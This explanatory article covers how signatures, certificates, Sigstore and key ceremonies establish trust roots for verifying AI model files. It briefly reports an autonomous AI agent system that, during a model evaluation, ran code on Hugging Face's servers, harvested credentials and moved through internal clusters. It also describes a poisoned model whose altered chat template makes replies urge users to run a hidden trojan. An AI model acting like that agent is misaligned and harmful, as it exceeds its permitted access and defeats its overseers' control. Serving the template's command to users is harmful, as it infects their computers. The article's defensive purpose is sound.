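# Distributing Trust Roots for Verifying the Provenance of AI Models

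## What a trust root does for an AI model

Publishers release an AI model as a set of files. Nearly all of the data is the weights, the numbers produced by training. The set also includes a configuration, a tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and often code. Users usually download the files from a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, names Hugging Face, Kaggle, ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo as examples. The files often spread beyond the hub, as other sites mirror them, companies keep copies on internal servers, and organisations with isolated networks carry them in on removable drives.

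A digital signature lets someone who receives a model's files check who released them and whether anyone has changed them since. This check depends on a trust root, which is the key, certificate or signed file that the recipient accepts without further proof and uses as the basis for all other trust.

### From a hash to a root

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text. Suppose an engineer downloads a copy from a mirror and wants to know whether it is the model OpenAI released. Suppose also that OpenAI signs its models.

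The engineer's simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest. The common hash SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-page letter or several hundred gigabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. So if she already has the right digest, she can hash her copy and compare the two digests.

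She still needs a reliable source for the digest. Many download pages print it next to the link, but a hash function involves no secret, so anyone can compute a digest for any file. An attacker who controls the page can replace both the model and the digest. Her comparison will then succeed, but it will show only that the download arrived undamaged. Keeping a digest from an earlier download doesn't solve the problem either. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, an essay on software package managers, points out that a recorded digest reveals later changes but cannot show that the bytes were ever the right ones. Fetching the digest over a secure connection from a page that OpenAI itself controls does work, and Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, count it as a form of signing. But she would have to visit the publisher's site for every release, which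 she can't do on a network with no outside connection.

A signature removes the need for that trip. The publisher generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. Write M for the model's files, H for the hash, sk for the private key and pk for the public one. Signing computes

s = Sign(sk, H(M)).

The engineer hashes the copy she received, M′, and computes Verify(pk, H(M′), s). The result is "true" if M′ matches M and s came from the private key that belongs to pk. Without sk, nobody can feasibly produce an s that passes for a different file. The mirror can store the signature and hand it on, but it cannot make a new one for an altered model. (A model has many files, so signing tools hash each one, list the digests in a manifest and sign the manifest.)

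All of this assumes that pk is OpenAI's. An attacker can generate a key pair, sign a doctored model with it, and post the public key as "OpenAI's key", and verification with that key will pass. Signing helps because users only have to authenticate one short key for many releases, rather than gigabytes of weights, but they still have to confirm that the key came from OpenAI.

The usual next step is a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. The body that signs it is a certificate authority. If the engineer holds the authority's public key, she can check the certificate and then use the OpenAI key it contains to check the model. If she doesn't, a second authority can certify the first, and a third can certify the second, forming a certificate chain.

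A chain of n certificates, each certifying the key below it, involves n + 1 keys, and nothing in the chain certifies the top one. The authority at the top can sign a certificate for its own key, and authorities do, but this proves only that whoever made the certificate holds the key. An attacker can make a self-signed certificate bearing any name. Packaging the evidence with the model doesn't solve the problem. *Sentry* describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing system, bundles the signature with a certificate chain or public key, but an attacker can supply a bundle too. The chain has to end in a key that the engineer received by some other route and had accepted before the download began.

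The engineer also needs to know which signer to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, takes the expected signer's identity and login provider as inputs from the user. Under a root that admits many publishers, a stranger's certificate traces back to the same root key as OpenAI's. If the engineer accepts any valid signature under that root, she may accept a model signed by someone other than OpenAI.

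### Parties and threats

The example has four parties: the publisher who releases and signs the model, the hub that stores it, the mirror that re-hosts it and the verifier who checks it. These roles can overlap. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, notes that anyone who downloads a model and releases a modified version also becomes a producer, with their own claims to sign. Kalu and Davis count two parties when a producer gives software directly to a user, three when a central registry sits between them and four when a mirror is added. The user must trust each added party not to have changed the software.

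*Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argued that attackers had already exploited some of the risks in this arrangement. Cases from 2026 illustrate the risks more concretely.

Someone can alter a model's files. In November 2026, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, described a scan of 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories by a security specialist, Düzgün. He found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. Five is a tiny share of the repositories, though it counts only what one scan found. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers appended a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights, where the software that runs the model never reads. They then changed the template that formats conversations so that each reply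 opened with a command to extract and start the program. The model otherwise worked normally, and a computer was infected only if the user ran the command. The original file's signature would fail on the altered copy, but the attackers could sign that copy themselves, and their signature would pass.

An attacker can impersonate a publisher without tampering with its files. Shortly after OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied its description nearly word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing malware. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security firm that found it, judged the counts "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make it look legitimate, according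 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, so they are a poor guide to the number of victims. Signatures would have protected only users who required OpenAI to be the signer. Someone who found the repository on the trending list and accepted any signer could have received a valid signature from Open-OSS.

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign as that publisher, and verification can't distinguish those signatures from the publisher's own. The risk is greatest when a publisher keeps one key online so that its release system can sign automatically, since, as Nesbitt explains, anyone who breaks into that machine can sign whatever they like. The best-known example from ordinary software is the SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI cites as a case of leaked signing keys, while Nesbitt places the compromise in the company's build server. The distinction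 hardly mattered to customers, because an intruder who controls the machine that builds and signs a release can sign malicious code without stealing the key.

The hub itself can also be attacked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported in July that an autonomous AI agent system had used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had revealed that its own models were involved, and OpenAI (2026) described the episode as a security incident during model evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. Software registries have had security problems too. Kalu and Davis describe a 2013 break-in at RubyGems.org, which distributes Ruby packages, and a 2016 bug there that could have let attackers replace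 some uploaded files.

In the July case, users had to rely on the hub's own investigation for assurance that their models were intact. With publishers' signatures and an independent root, they could have checked for themselves, though whether a well-secured hub makes this unnecessary is disputed. Signing protects against a compromised distributor altering a model only if users verify the signature and got their root from somewhere else, so CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates this risk seems too strong. The distributor could also serve an old, correctly signed release that has a known flaw.

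### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the engineer's check succeeds, with OpenAI's name in the certificate and a root she trusts at the top of the chain. She knows that her files are byte for byte the ones signed with the private key that the chain ties to OpenAI. She can conclude that OpenAI signed them only if the authorities certified the right key and nobody has stolen it.

She has learned nothing about whether the model is any good. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on training and data. Signing also does not rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. If the publisher trained one in, knowingly or not, the signature still verifies. The clearest example again comes from software. The attacker behind the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, was a maintainer whom the project trusted to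 prepare its release archives. The attacker inserted the malicious code at that step, as Nesbitt recounts, so a signature by that maintainer would have been genuine.

Publishers can sign a model's files and also statements about the model, such as a claim that it came from a certain training process or reached a certain benchmark score. These signed statements, called attestations, also show only who made the claim, not whether it is true. If the claim turns out to be false, the verifier can stop trusting that party.

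The guarantee also covers only the signed files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on a setup in which the signature covered only some files, such as the weights, and people kept editing templates and metadata afterwards. The attack works through those unsigned parts. Signing the entire release and verifying all of it when the model runs prevents the attack by construction, though the paper describes complete signing as rare on open hubs.

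The engineer faces a harder problem when running a converted model. Many people use a quantized copy, in which a third party has stored the weights at lower precision so that they fit on an ordinary computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored copy, and that no signature links the copy to the original publisher's weights. Repeating the conversion and comparing digests would establish that link, so they checked whether outsiders could do it. They looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies. None of the 198 within scope recorded enough information to meet their test.

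That zero is less damning because the format has no field for the missing details of the software build. In a trial on four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor, so the obstacle there was mostly missing documentation. Still, an exact reproduction shows only that the conversion was done as claimed, and it would not reveal a flaw planted in the original weights.

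A Sigstore signature identifies the signer but does not record which site supplied the file (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026). This is a weakness for a company that wants to accept files from only one approved source, but it helps the engineer who downloads from a mirror, because the same signature works wherever she found the copy.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit infers a model's ancestry by comparing weights rather than relying on signed provenance. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reported in April 2026 that the kit misjudged 4 of 111 pairs of models in Cisco's own test. The kit needs no cooperation from the publisher, but it is designed to recognise a modified model as a relative of the original, so a high score cannot show that a copy is unaltered.

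### The decisions behind a root

Anyone who wants to establish a trust root for models has to settle the following:

- What kind of key will publishers sign with, and which files must a signature cover? The OpenSSF Model Signing format, for one, accepts several kinds of key.
- Who holds the root's private keys, and how many holders must agree to a change? In the design that Nesbitt describes, the root keys stay offline and come out about once a year, and changing which keys are trusted takes several of them.
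- Which publishers or certificate authorities does the root admit, and on what evidence of identity?
- Does the root arrive inside software or hardware that verifiers already have, or do they look up keys in a central registry? A registry's answers need authenticating too, so the second route still requires some first key.
- Whose signature counts for which model? Without a rule here, Open-OSS can pass for OpenAI.
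- When does the check run, and what happens to a model that fails it or has no signature?
- How long does the root last, how do its keepers replace it after a theft, and what becomes of the models already signed under it?
- Who does the work of signing and checking, and what would persuade them to do it?

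## Choosing how to sign a model

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation, lets publishers choose what kind of key to sign their models with. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists bare keys, self-signed certificates, certificates from an organisation's own authority, and keyless signing through Sigstore. All four produce nearly the same signature file, but they differ in what the publisher has to guard, what the verifier needs beforehand, and how much damage a thief can do.

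### What goes into an OMS signature

Suppose a model has three files. The signing tool hashes each one and writes a manifest that pairs every path with its digest (invented and shortened here):

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` (the weights) | 4be1… |
| `config.json` | 90c7… |
| `tokenizer.json` | e25a… |

The tool can split a very large file into pieces and hash several at once. Meiklejohn and colleagues' position paper describes an implementation that splits the file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, each 1 GB by default. The file's digest is H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end.

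Next, the tool puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which identifies the artifact by name and digest, and a predicate, which contains the claim. Descriptions of OMS differ on where the file list goes. The signing package's page, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), puts the pairs of paths and digests in the subject. On the project's issue tracker, the developer ralphbean describes the subject as a single root hash for the whole model (*How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*). The difference matters to people writing tools, but the signature covers the entire statement in both versions.

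The tool signs the statement and puts it in an envelope with the signature. It then wraps the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material needed to check the signature. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, this material is a public key or certificate chain for ordinary keys, and a certificate plus a log entry for keyless signing. The tool uses the bundle format even when Sigstore's services aren't used. It saves the bundle as a separate file, `model.sig` by default, which the publisher stores beside the model. CoSAI prefers a separate file because embedding signatures would require adapting every model format.

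Suppose an attacker edits `config.json` on a mirror. The engineer's tool first checks the signature, which passes because the signed list is unchanged. It then hashes her files and gets 1d3f… for `config.json` where the list has 90c7…, so verification fails. The attacker could write the new digest into the list, but then the signature would no longer match. Signing the new list with a different key would also fail, as long as the tool expects the publisher as signer.

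An added file is easier to miss. If the attacker leaves the three files alone and adds `loader.py`, every digest on the list still matches, and a tool that checked only the listed files would accept the model. The OMS tool builds a fresh manifest from the directory and compares the two, so the fourth file makes verification fail. Verifiers can turn this protection off. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to checking add-ons for AI agents, gives a flag that permits unsigned files, but it recommends strict verification for production releases.

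Verification also fails if a file is missing. Red Hat deleted `config.json` from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, and the tool, with its default settings, reported a signature mismatch. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants only part of a release. CoSAI points out that separate digests let users check just the files they need, which helps when a hub offers the same weights in several formats. The manifest contains enough information to do this.

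One signature over the whole list also prevents mismatched files from passing verification. Red Hat notes that if each file is signed separately, users could mix signed files that the publisher never meant to go together. An old tokenizer and new weights, for example, might each have a valid signature and still make a broken model.

Some files have to stay off the list. A signature file can't contain its own digest, and the tool skips data belonging to Git, the version-control system in which many repositories store models. Attestations that people add later, such as security scans, are harder to handle. A second proposal, ralphbean's *OMS model signature and other attestations*, considers a repository that collects them in one growing file. If the model's signature covered that file, each new attestation would break the signature. The proposal therefore leaves attestations out and gives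 each its own signature. Someone can then delete an attestation without breaking the model's signature, so a verifier who needs a particular one must have a rule that requires it.

The publisher also has to decide when to sign. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the model between training and release. It also sees value in a further attestation at publication. A signature made only at release proves which files the publisher released, but gives users no evidence that those files match what came out of training.

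### Keys and certificates that the publisher keeps

A bare key pair is the simplest option, and a publisher can generate one with two commands. The publisher must guard the private key for as long as verifiers accept it. Each verifier needs an authentic copy of the public key, which the bundle alone can't provide. This works well enough for a company that signs models for its own servers, but a verifier who uses models from fifty publishers must obtain at least fifty keys and keep them up to date.

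If someone steals the private key, the publisher has to send every verifier a new public key. Older signatures also become doubtful, because a bare-key bundle includes no independent evidence of when the publisher signed. If the key leaked in March, a verifier can't tell a genuine February signature from one the thief made in April. The safe course is to re-sign every model still in use.

Keeping the private key inside a hardware device makes it harder to steal. The signing tool supports devices that use PKCS #11, a standard interface to security hardware. An intruder on the signing machine may still be able to use the key there, but cannot copy it off the device.

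A self-signed certificate puts the public key in a standard file with a name and validity dates. As with a bare key, the publisher has to protect the private key, and the verifier has to get the certificate from a trustworthy source. Theft of the private key also has the same consequences, because no higher authority can revoke the certificate. The format mostly helps with compatibility, since some software expects certificates. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

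Running its own certificate authority (CA) takes work, but it lets an organisation give verifiers one root certificate that covers every team and its future keys. The CA's key, which the organisation can keep offline, certifies the keys that individual teams use to sign models. If someone steals a team's key, the CA revokes that key's certificate and issues a new one under the same root, but verifiers will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they learn of the revocation. Theft of the CA's own key is much worse, because the thief can issue certificates to anyone and every verifier needs a new root.

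An organisation's existing certificate authority may be unsuitable for model signing. In Maruseac and colleagues' commands for certificates, the verifier supplies a root certificate but not the signer's expected name. A successful check would then show only that someone with a suitable certificate under that root signed the model. A company whose general-purpose authority issues signing certificates to many teams would do better to create a separate authority for models.

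### Keyless signing

Keyless signing removes the long-lived key. Sigstore recommends it as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which issues a token, a short signed message confirming control of the account. An automated pipeline can get its own token from a service such as GitHub Actions or GitLab CI.
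2. The signing tool generates a new key pair in memory and uses the private key to sign the publisher's identity, which proves that it holds the key.
3. The tool sends the token, public key and proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the account and the login provider. It also publishes the certificate in a public log.
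4. The tool signs the model's statement and sends the signature, certificate and signed metadata to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log for signatures.
5. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof of inclusion. The tool puts the proof and the certificate in the bundle, and the publisher never needs the private key again.

The proof of inclusion relies on a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of log entries into one hash. Take a log with four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄. Rekor combines them in pairs,

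h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),

then computes the top hash, H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), and signs it. To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the entry to get h₃, works up to the top, and compares the result with the hash that Rekor signed. The proof grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, so even a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes. If Rekor altered or removed an old entry, the top hash would change, and outsiders who had kept earlier signed hashes could detect it.

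Most people will download the model long after the certificate has expired. They need to know whether it was valid when the publisher signed. In the design that Sigstore's *Security model* described in 2022, Rekor supplies this evidence by attaching a signed time to each entry. If the certificate is valid from t₀ to t₁ and Rekor logged the signature at time t, the verifier checks that

t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁.

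A signature that Rekor logged at 14:03, under a certificate valid from 14:00 to 14:10, will therefore still verify years later. Someone who recovers the private key the next day can't use it, because any new signature would be logged after the certificate expired. Both results depend on Rekor's clock. Sigstore concedes that Rekor's operator could fake the time fairly easily for a short period, though it would be hard to do so over the long term.

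The verifier needs the publisher's expected account name and login provider, along with Sigstore's root, which a group of keyholders controls. With these and the bundle, the verifier can check the signature offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues found that the check added about 6 milliseconds to the time taken to hash the files.

With Sigstore, the publisher's login becomes the main target for attackers. Someone who takes over the publisher's account, or compromises the login provider, can get a genuine certificate and sign malicious models with it. Sigstore does not prevent this, but it helps the publisher detect it. Verifiers must reject any certificate missing from the public log, so a usable certificate has to appear there under the publisher's name. A publisher that monitors the log for its name will find an entry it can't explain. Monitoring can also expose a rogue employee or a certificate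 that Fulcio issued wrongly.

But Fulcio does not monitor its own log, and Sigstore warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no third party monitors it. When Sigstore released version 1.1.1 of the signing package in October 2025, it was still developing a monitor for publishers to run. Even a publisher who monitors the log can discover a malicious signature only after it exists, and anyone who checked the model in the meantime saw it pass verification.

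The publisher also depends on services it doesn't control. It can't sign models if Fulcio, Rekor or its login provider is down, although users can still verify models that already have bundles.

The log also creates a privacy risk. Each certificate includes the signer's identity, often an email address, and the log is permanent, so an employee who signs with a personal account can't remove the address later. For a pipeline on GitHub Actions, the identity includes the names of the organisation, the repository and the workflow file, which may reveal an internal project. The log exposes digests rather than weights, but outsiders can also see when and how often an identity signs, so a company that follows CoSAI's advice to sign early could reveal activity on a model months before its release.

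A publisher can limit the exposure by signing with a role account instead of a person's. It can also run a private Sigstore instance, which keeps the entries in-house but prevents outsiders from scrutinizing them.

### What large publishers do

NVIDIA uses certificates. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls NVIDIA the first major model hub to offer signing. A user downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then verifies the signature with the open-source OMS tool. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NIM, the company's packaged software for running models, automatically compares checksums but leaves signature verification to the user.

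Users who follow the instructions download the certificate from NGC's own web address. An attacker who controlled that service could give a first-time user a false certificate along with a doctored model. A user who had saved the real certificate earlier would be safe from this attack.

NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta made. NVIDIA's signature does not show that the files match Meta's originals, so a user who cares about that has to trust NVIDIA or find evidence from Meta.

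IBM uses keyless signing for its Granite models and tells users to verify the signature against the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com, a role address that keeps employees' names out of the log. It describes signing as a service to security-conscious users and a way to gather feedback, which suggests that signing is still a trial.

Google's security team worked with Sigstore and Kaggle, the Google-owned hub, on signing that publishers would hardly notice. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a design in which publishers upload models as usual. The hub acts as the login provider, gets a short-lived certificate in the uploader's name, signs the model and displays its status. Access controls limit who can sign for an organisation. The case study describes this both as a prototype experiment and as a completed integration, so it is weak evidence that Kaggle signs models routinely.

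This convenience creates a risk, because the hub now both vouches for the uploader's identity and makes the signature. An intruder who controlled the hub could sign an altered model as any of its publishers, and the signature would verify. An independent signature should protect users from exactly this attack. Stolen upload credentials are another risk. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite the discovery of 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. If a hub signed uploads automatically, an attacker with such a token might get a valid signature without extra effort. The log would record these events, but the real publishers would have to notice them. Publishers can avoid both problems by signing before they upload, with an identity that doesn't come from the hub.

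Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with GPG, an older system in which they manage their own keys. As of December 2025, it did not add OMS signatures to uploads, according to ralphbean, who said that working with the company on adding them was part of the OMS roadmap.

### The case for Sigstore

Meiklejohn and colleagues made the fullest case for signing models with Sigstore in their position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that detection is a more realistic aim than prevention, because technology can't prevent many attacks on models, which rely on deception and leaked credentials. They cite the precedent of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates introduced after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate authority. They also compare Sigstore with other signing systems. Sigsum has a log but leaves users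 to manage their own keys. The Notary Project also requires key management and has no log. SCITT is closer to Sigstore, but it requires one signature format and was at an early stage.

They address two objections to acting now. The first is that machine-learning tools change too quickly, to which they reply that hubs can adopt signing without waiting for changes to the software that trains models. The second is the computing time signing requires, which they measured on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Hashing and signing took about 1.5 seconds for the 30 GB Llama-3.1-8B and about 32 minutes for the 2.3 TB Llama-3.1-405B. Hashing took all but about half a second in each case.

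The smaller figure is optimistic because the machine had 240 GB of memory and could read parts of a small model from memory instead of disk. At the speed measured for the largest model, about 1.2 GB per second, the 30 GB model would take around 25 seconds. That is still short for something a publisher does once per release. But hashing takes the same time with any kind of key, so the result supports signing in general but not Sigstore in particular. The benchmark also leaves out the staff time for monitoring logs and managing accounts, work that Sigstore's protection depends on.

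Logging can assure users that they are seeing the same version of a model as everyone else, as Meiklejohn and colleagues claim, but only if someone checks the log for conflicting entries. An inclusion proof shows only that one entry is in the log. A publisher, or a thief using its account, could log a second set of files under the same model name and send it to a chosen target. Both copies would verify, although the duplicate would be discoverable in the log.

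The paper also proposes that a trainer publish a commitment to its training data, a short value that fixes the dataset without revealing it. The trainer could later prove whether a particular item was in the set. To make the commitment, the trainer uses a secret key and a function whose results outsiders can check to compute a random-looking position for each item Dᵢ. At that position it stores the hash H(Dᵢ, rᵢ), where rᵢ is a random number that hides the item. It then builds a Merkle tree over the positions and publishes the top hash. If a novelist asks whether the set includes her book, the trainer computes the book's position, proves that the position is correct, and shows that it either holds an entry or is empty. In the paper's test, committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

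A trainer that used a novelist's book can leave it out of the tree, and the proof of absence will still verify. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are meaningful only if the commitment matches the data actually used. They suggest that a trainer could show its data to a regulator, train inside secure hardware, or publish a zero-knowledge proof, which would demonstrate correct training without revealing the data. They also report that no proof system was yet practical for large models. Even if the commitment is honest, proving that the novel is absent doesn't rule out a near-identical copy, because an item's position in the tree depends on its exact contents. A copy with one comma changed would have a different position.

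A signed commitment would still have some use. The trainer couldn't quietly replace it after a lawsuit began, and if other evidence showed that the book was in the training data, the signature would show that the trainer had made a false claim. OMS does not yet support this. Version 1.1.1 signs file digests, and Sigstore plans to add model-card information in the future. The proposal by ralphbean would instead keep such claims in separate attestations.

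The case for Sigstore is strongest for a small publisher that would otherwise keep a private key on a laptop. A company that already runs a well-guarded certificate authority gains less, mainly a public record and evidence of when it signed each model, and it has more to lose from exposing its release activity. The table compares how the options meet common needs. In it, "keyless" means the public Sigstore service.

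| Need | Bare key | Self-signed certificate | Own CA | Keyless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long-lived signing key to guard | No | No | No | Yes, but the publisher must guard its login |
| One root for many signers | No | No | Yes | Yes, with an expected identity for each |
| Recovery from theft without a new root | No | No | Yes, if the thief took only a signing key and verifiers check revocation | Yes, by recovering the account, though the thief's signatures still verify |
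| Signing on an isolated network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifying offline | Yes, with the key in advance | Yes, with the certificate in advance | Yes, but news of revocations must arrive separately | Yes, with Sigstore's root and the bundle |
| Evidence of when the publisher signed | No | No | No | Yes |
| Private identities and release activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public trace of misuse | No | No | No | Yes, if someone monitors the logs |

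## Setting up a root: who holds the keys and who is admitted

Keyless signing spares publishers from guarding a long-lived key, but Sigstore itself still depends on long-lived keys, which five people hold on hardware tokens. Verifiers learn which certificate authority and logs belong to Sigstore from files that these five people control with their keys. A thief with enough of the keys could add their own authority and log to the files, then sign models as OpenAI, IBM or anyone else. Verifiers who picked up the change would accept the signatures.

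Whoever sets up a root has to protect its keys and decide whom to admit. Engineers have fairly settled methods for protecting keys. Admission is more contentious because whoever controls it can shut out a competitor.

### The key ceremony

Keyholders often generate root keys at a ceremony, a scheduled event held in front of witnesses. If someone generates a key alone, nobody else can tell later whether they kept a copy. Witnesses and cameras reduce that doubt but don't remove it, since neither can reveal what happens inside a hardware token.

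Sigstore created its first root keys in June 2021. The plan, in CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), was for five keyholders from different companies, industries and regions to create their keys during a live stream. They would publish the public keys in a repository where viewers could check them as they appeared. The instructions in Sigstore's *root-signing* repository describe the procedure:

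1. The community chooses five keyholders and a conductor, who need not hold a key. It also lists the certificates and public keys that the root will vouch for.
2. Each keyholder adds a public key to the repository. The private key stays on the token.
3. The conductor prepares the root file, which names the five keys and says how many must sign a change.
4. The keyholders sign the root file and the list of certificates and keys.
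5. Two lower-ranking keys sign the files that keep the list current, and the project publishes everything.

The list includes Fulcio's certificate and the public keys of Sigstore's logs. The keyholders' tokens don't control Fulcio, so someone who broke into Fulcio could issue false certificates without using a token. The services on the list therefore need separate protection, because the ceremony protects only the list.

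The lower-ranking keys exist because some files need a new signature every few days, and gathering five people that often would be impractical. Sigstore kept these keys online in Google's cloud key service, where an automated job could use them. Someone who stole them could keep verifiers on an old version of the list, but couldn't add an authority to it. The keyholders could then replace the stolen keys without changing their own.

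The internet's naming system divides the work in the same way, but more formally. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) holds ceremonies in secure buildings, where it uses the system's main key to sign a working key for the coming quarter. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) records a February ceremony in California, which also introduced a backup hardware module. *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) covers the next ceremony, held in Virginia in April, whose agenda included destroying two old modules. IANA broadcast both ceremonies live and published separate audit footage.

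Sigstore's routine is now much lighter. In its manual, Sigstore asks keyholders to be available two or three times a year, plus emergencies, and to take their token on long trips or warn the other keyholders. For each change, they read a request on GitHub, check that it looks sensible, run a signing program and submit the signature. This costs far less than flying people to a vault. Outsiders can inspect the proposed changes and the signatures but can't see how each keyholder handles a token.

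### Sigstore's five keyholders

Any change to Sigstore's root needs signatures from three of its five keyholders, according to a March 2025 status table (Sigstore, 2025). The five account names in the table match the people in the root-signing repository. Bob Callaway, Dan Lorenc, Marina Moore and Santiago Torres-Arias have held keys since June 2021, and Joshua Lock joined in July 2022, when Luke Hinds left.

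Sigstore describes the group as a rotation of people from varying companies and academic institutions, but only one keyholder was replaced between the ceremony and the March 2025 table. In January 2023, a developer opened a proposal on Sigstore's issue tracker to evaluate term limits. Long service has advantages because experienced keyholders make fewer mistakes and every handover carries some risk. It also makes the group harder to influence from outside, which can be good or bad.

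The mix of employers has changed more than the people. An older list by the Tor Project, which develops anonymity software, places Callaway and Lorenc at Google, Hinds at Red Hat, Moore at New York University and Torres-Arias at Purdue. The record from Sigstore (2024) shows that by March 2024 Lorenc was approving changes to the root from an address at Chainguard, a software security company. His move made the group less dependent on Google, but another move could reverse that. A root that relies on keyholders having separate employers needs a rule for when two of them come to work at the same one.

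### How many signatures to require

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of theft over some period, and that the thefts are independent. The figure is invented, but it shows what a threshold does. With n keys, a threshold of k and a chance p of losing each key to a thief, the chance that the thief gets enough keys is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of n. For three of five, the terms are:

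- exactly three stolen: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.00113
- exactly four stolen: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.00003
- all five stolen: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

The total is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a root that depends on a single key.

A higher threshold makes theft harder but a lockout more likely, because keyholders lose tokens, forget PINs and die. If fewer working keys remain than the threshold requires, the group can't change the list or renew the root file before it expires. The root file in Sigstore's March 2025 table was due to expire that August, so a lockout would have become urgent within five months. The table below also gives each key a separate 5% chance of being lost.

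| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance of a lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures makes the risk of theft negligible, but the group then has nearly a one-in-four chance of locking itself out. Requiring three balances the two risks, because a thief would have to steal three keys and the group would have to lose three to be locked out. A group that feared theft much more than lockout could reasonably require four.

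Replacing stolen keys quickly lowers the risk further. If a keyholder reports a stolen token and the others remove its key within a week, the thief has to collect three keys in that week. The thief has much longer if nobody notices the theft.

### When keys fail together

These figures assume that each key is compromised independently of the others, which is hard to achieve. Suppose two of the five keyholders work for the same company and store their tokens in the same office, where a single burglary, still with a 5% chance, would take both. The thief would then need only one of the other three keys, and the chance of reaching the threshold would rise from 0.12% to about 0.73%. With three keyholders in that office, it would be 5%, the same as for a single key. Their employer could also order all three to sign, without any theft.

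Identical devices are another shared weakness. Sigstore's keyholders all use YubiKeys, a brand of hardware token. In *yubikey updates*, an issue on the project's tracker, jku reported that a flaw disclosed in 2024 probably affected some or all of their tokens. An attacker who had a token, its PIN and specialised equipment could copy the signing key, and might leave no sign of the theft if they then returned the token. The attacker would still have had to reach three people, so jku recommended phasing the keys out without hurry.

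If replacing the tokens changes three or more keys at once, both the old and the new keys have to sign, and jku thought the signing software might not yet handle that case. One alternative was to replace fewer than three at a time.

Bad software is a greater threat than theft to a group of keyholders who all use the same tools. Sigstore's keyholders all install the same signing program, and a malicious version could show them a harmless change while having the token sign a different one. If such an event had a 1% chance of compromising all the keys at once, the total risk would be about 1.1%, nearly ten times the risk from independent thefts alone. Adding more keyholders would hardly reduce that risk, but having some of them use different tokens and separately written software would.

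A threshold also does little to prevent honest mistakes. If all five people misunderstand a request in the same way, they will produce five valid signatures.

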